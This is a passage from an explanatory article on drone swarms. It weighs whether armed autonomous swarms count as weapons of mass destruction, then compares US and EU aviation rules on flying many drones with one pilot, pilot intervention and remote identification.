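Zachary Kallenborn, an American defence analyst, proposed a different legal category in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), arguing that armed, fully autonomous swarms count as weapons of mass destruction. A large enough swarm could kill as many people as some chemical or biological weapons. It could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers, and no person would control each attack to make up for that. He did not claim that swarms could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent, partly because defenders have many ways to stop drones.

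The number of drones required weakens the comparison between swarms and weapons of mass destruction. In 1948 a UN commission defined these weapons as atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, along with future weapons of comparable destructive effect. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people. If each drone killed one person, an equally deadly attack would need at least 70,000 drones, far more than the largest light show has used. Some chemical attacks have killed far fewer people, so a swarm of several thousand drones could be comparable to those, though the seven drones reported over Velykyi Burluk could not.

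Whether a weapon is autonomous is a separate matter from how many people it can kill. A thousand drones with a thousand pilots could kill as many people as a thousand autonomous ones, and a nuclear missile is a weapon of mass destruction even if it stays under strict human control until launch. Kallenborn would answer that autonomy makes mass attacks practical, since few groups can find a thousand trained pilots. This is a good reason to worry about autonomous swarms, but it concerns who could carry out such an attack more than what kind of weapon they would use.

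Definitions also vary with their purpose. American criminal law counts an ordinary bomb or grenade as a weapon of mass destruction, so one drone carrying a grenade would qualify. Arms control treaties use the term much more narrowly. If a treaty covered swarms, governments would have to decide how many drones make a swarm, and a country could stay below the limit by launching several smaller groups.

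The label might still help keep large swarms away from terrorists by encouraging states to control exports and share intelligence. The limits that the Red Cross proposes seem more useful for protecting civilians because they apply to swarms of any size.

### Civilian swarms

Aviation authorities assume that every drone has a pilot. In the United States, the rules for small commercial drones (Part 107) forbid one person to fly more than one at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this limit, and does so for light shows. Europe sorts flights by risk. Simple flights fall in the "open" category and need no permission. A flight with many drones and one pilot usually needs authorisation in the "specific" category, for which the operator submits a risk assessment.

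| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **One pilot for many drones** | Only with a waiver | Usually only with an authorisation |
| **A pilot able to intervene** | Required under Part 107 | Required in the open category; an authorisation can allow flights without it |
| **Identification by radio** | Required for nearly all commercial drones | Required for most drones above 250 grams and in the specific category |

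The requirement that a pilot be able to intervene is a bigger obstacle than the number of drones. Under Part 107 the pilot must be able to direct the aircraft, and the FAA cannot waive this rule. Part 107 does not require the pilot to use radio, so in theory a lamp might be enough, but it would be hard to convince an inspector that a lamp could reach every drone in a swarm. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for largely automated flights out of the pilot's sight, with one person overseeing several aircraft.

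European law is more permissive about autonomous flight. It defines an autonomous operation as one in which the pilot cannot intervene. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency excludes such flights from the open category but allows them in the specific category if the operator can show that they are safe. A swarm that nobody can contact could therefore be legal in principle, but its operator would need evidence about group behaviour that engineers still find difficult to produce.

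The clearest conflict is over identification, because both systems require drones to broadcast a number and their position by radio, in a form that an ordinary phone can receive. American drones must also send the location of the pilot or the take-off point. A drone with no transmitter cannot comply, though in the United States it could still fly within the pilot's sight at certain approved sites, such as those that model aircraft clubs use, or with special permission for research.

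But a swarm that coordinates without radio can still carry radios. The ten drones over the maize field could carry identification beacons and receivers for the pilot's orders while keeping their distance from one another by sight alone. They would then meet the identification rules without depending on the beacons to stay together. If the beacons failed in flight, the drones would be breaking the law but could still avoid one another.

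In Europe, the search for the missing child might come under national rules instead, because the EU's aviation law doesn't cover search and rescue by public authorities, or police, firefighting and military flights. A farmer who used the same ten drones to inspect the maize would need the European authorisation.
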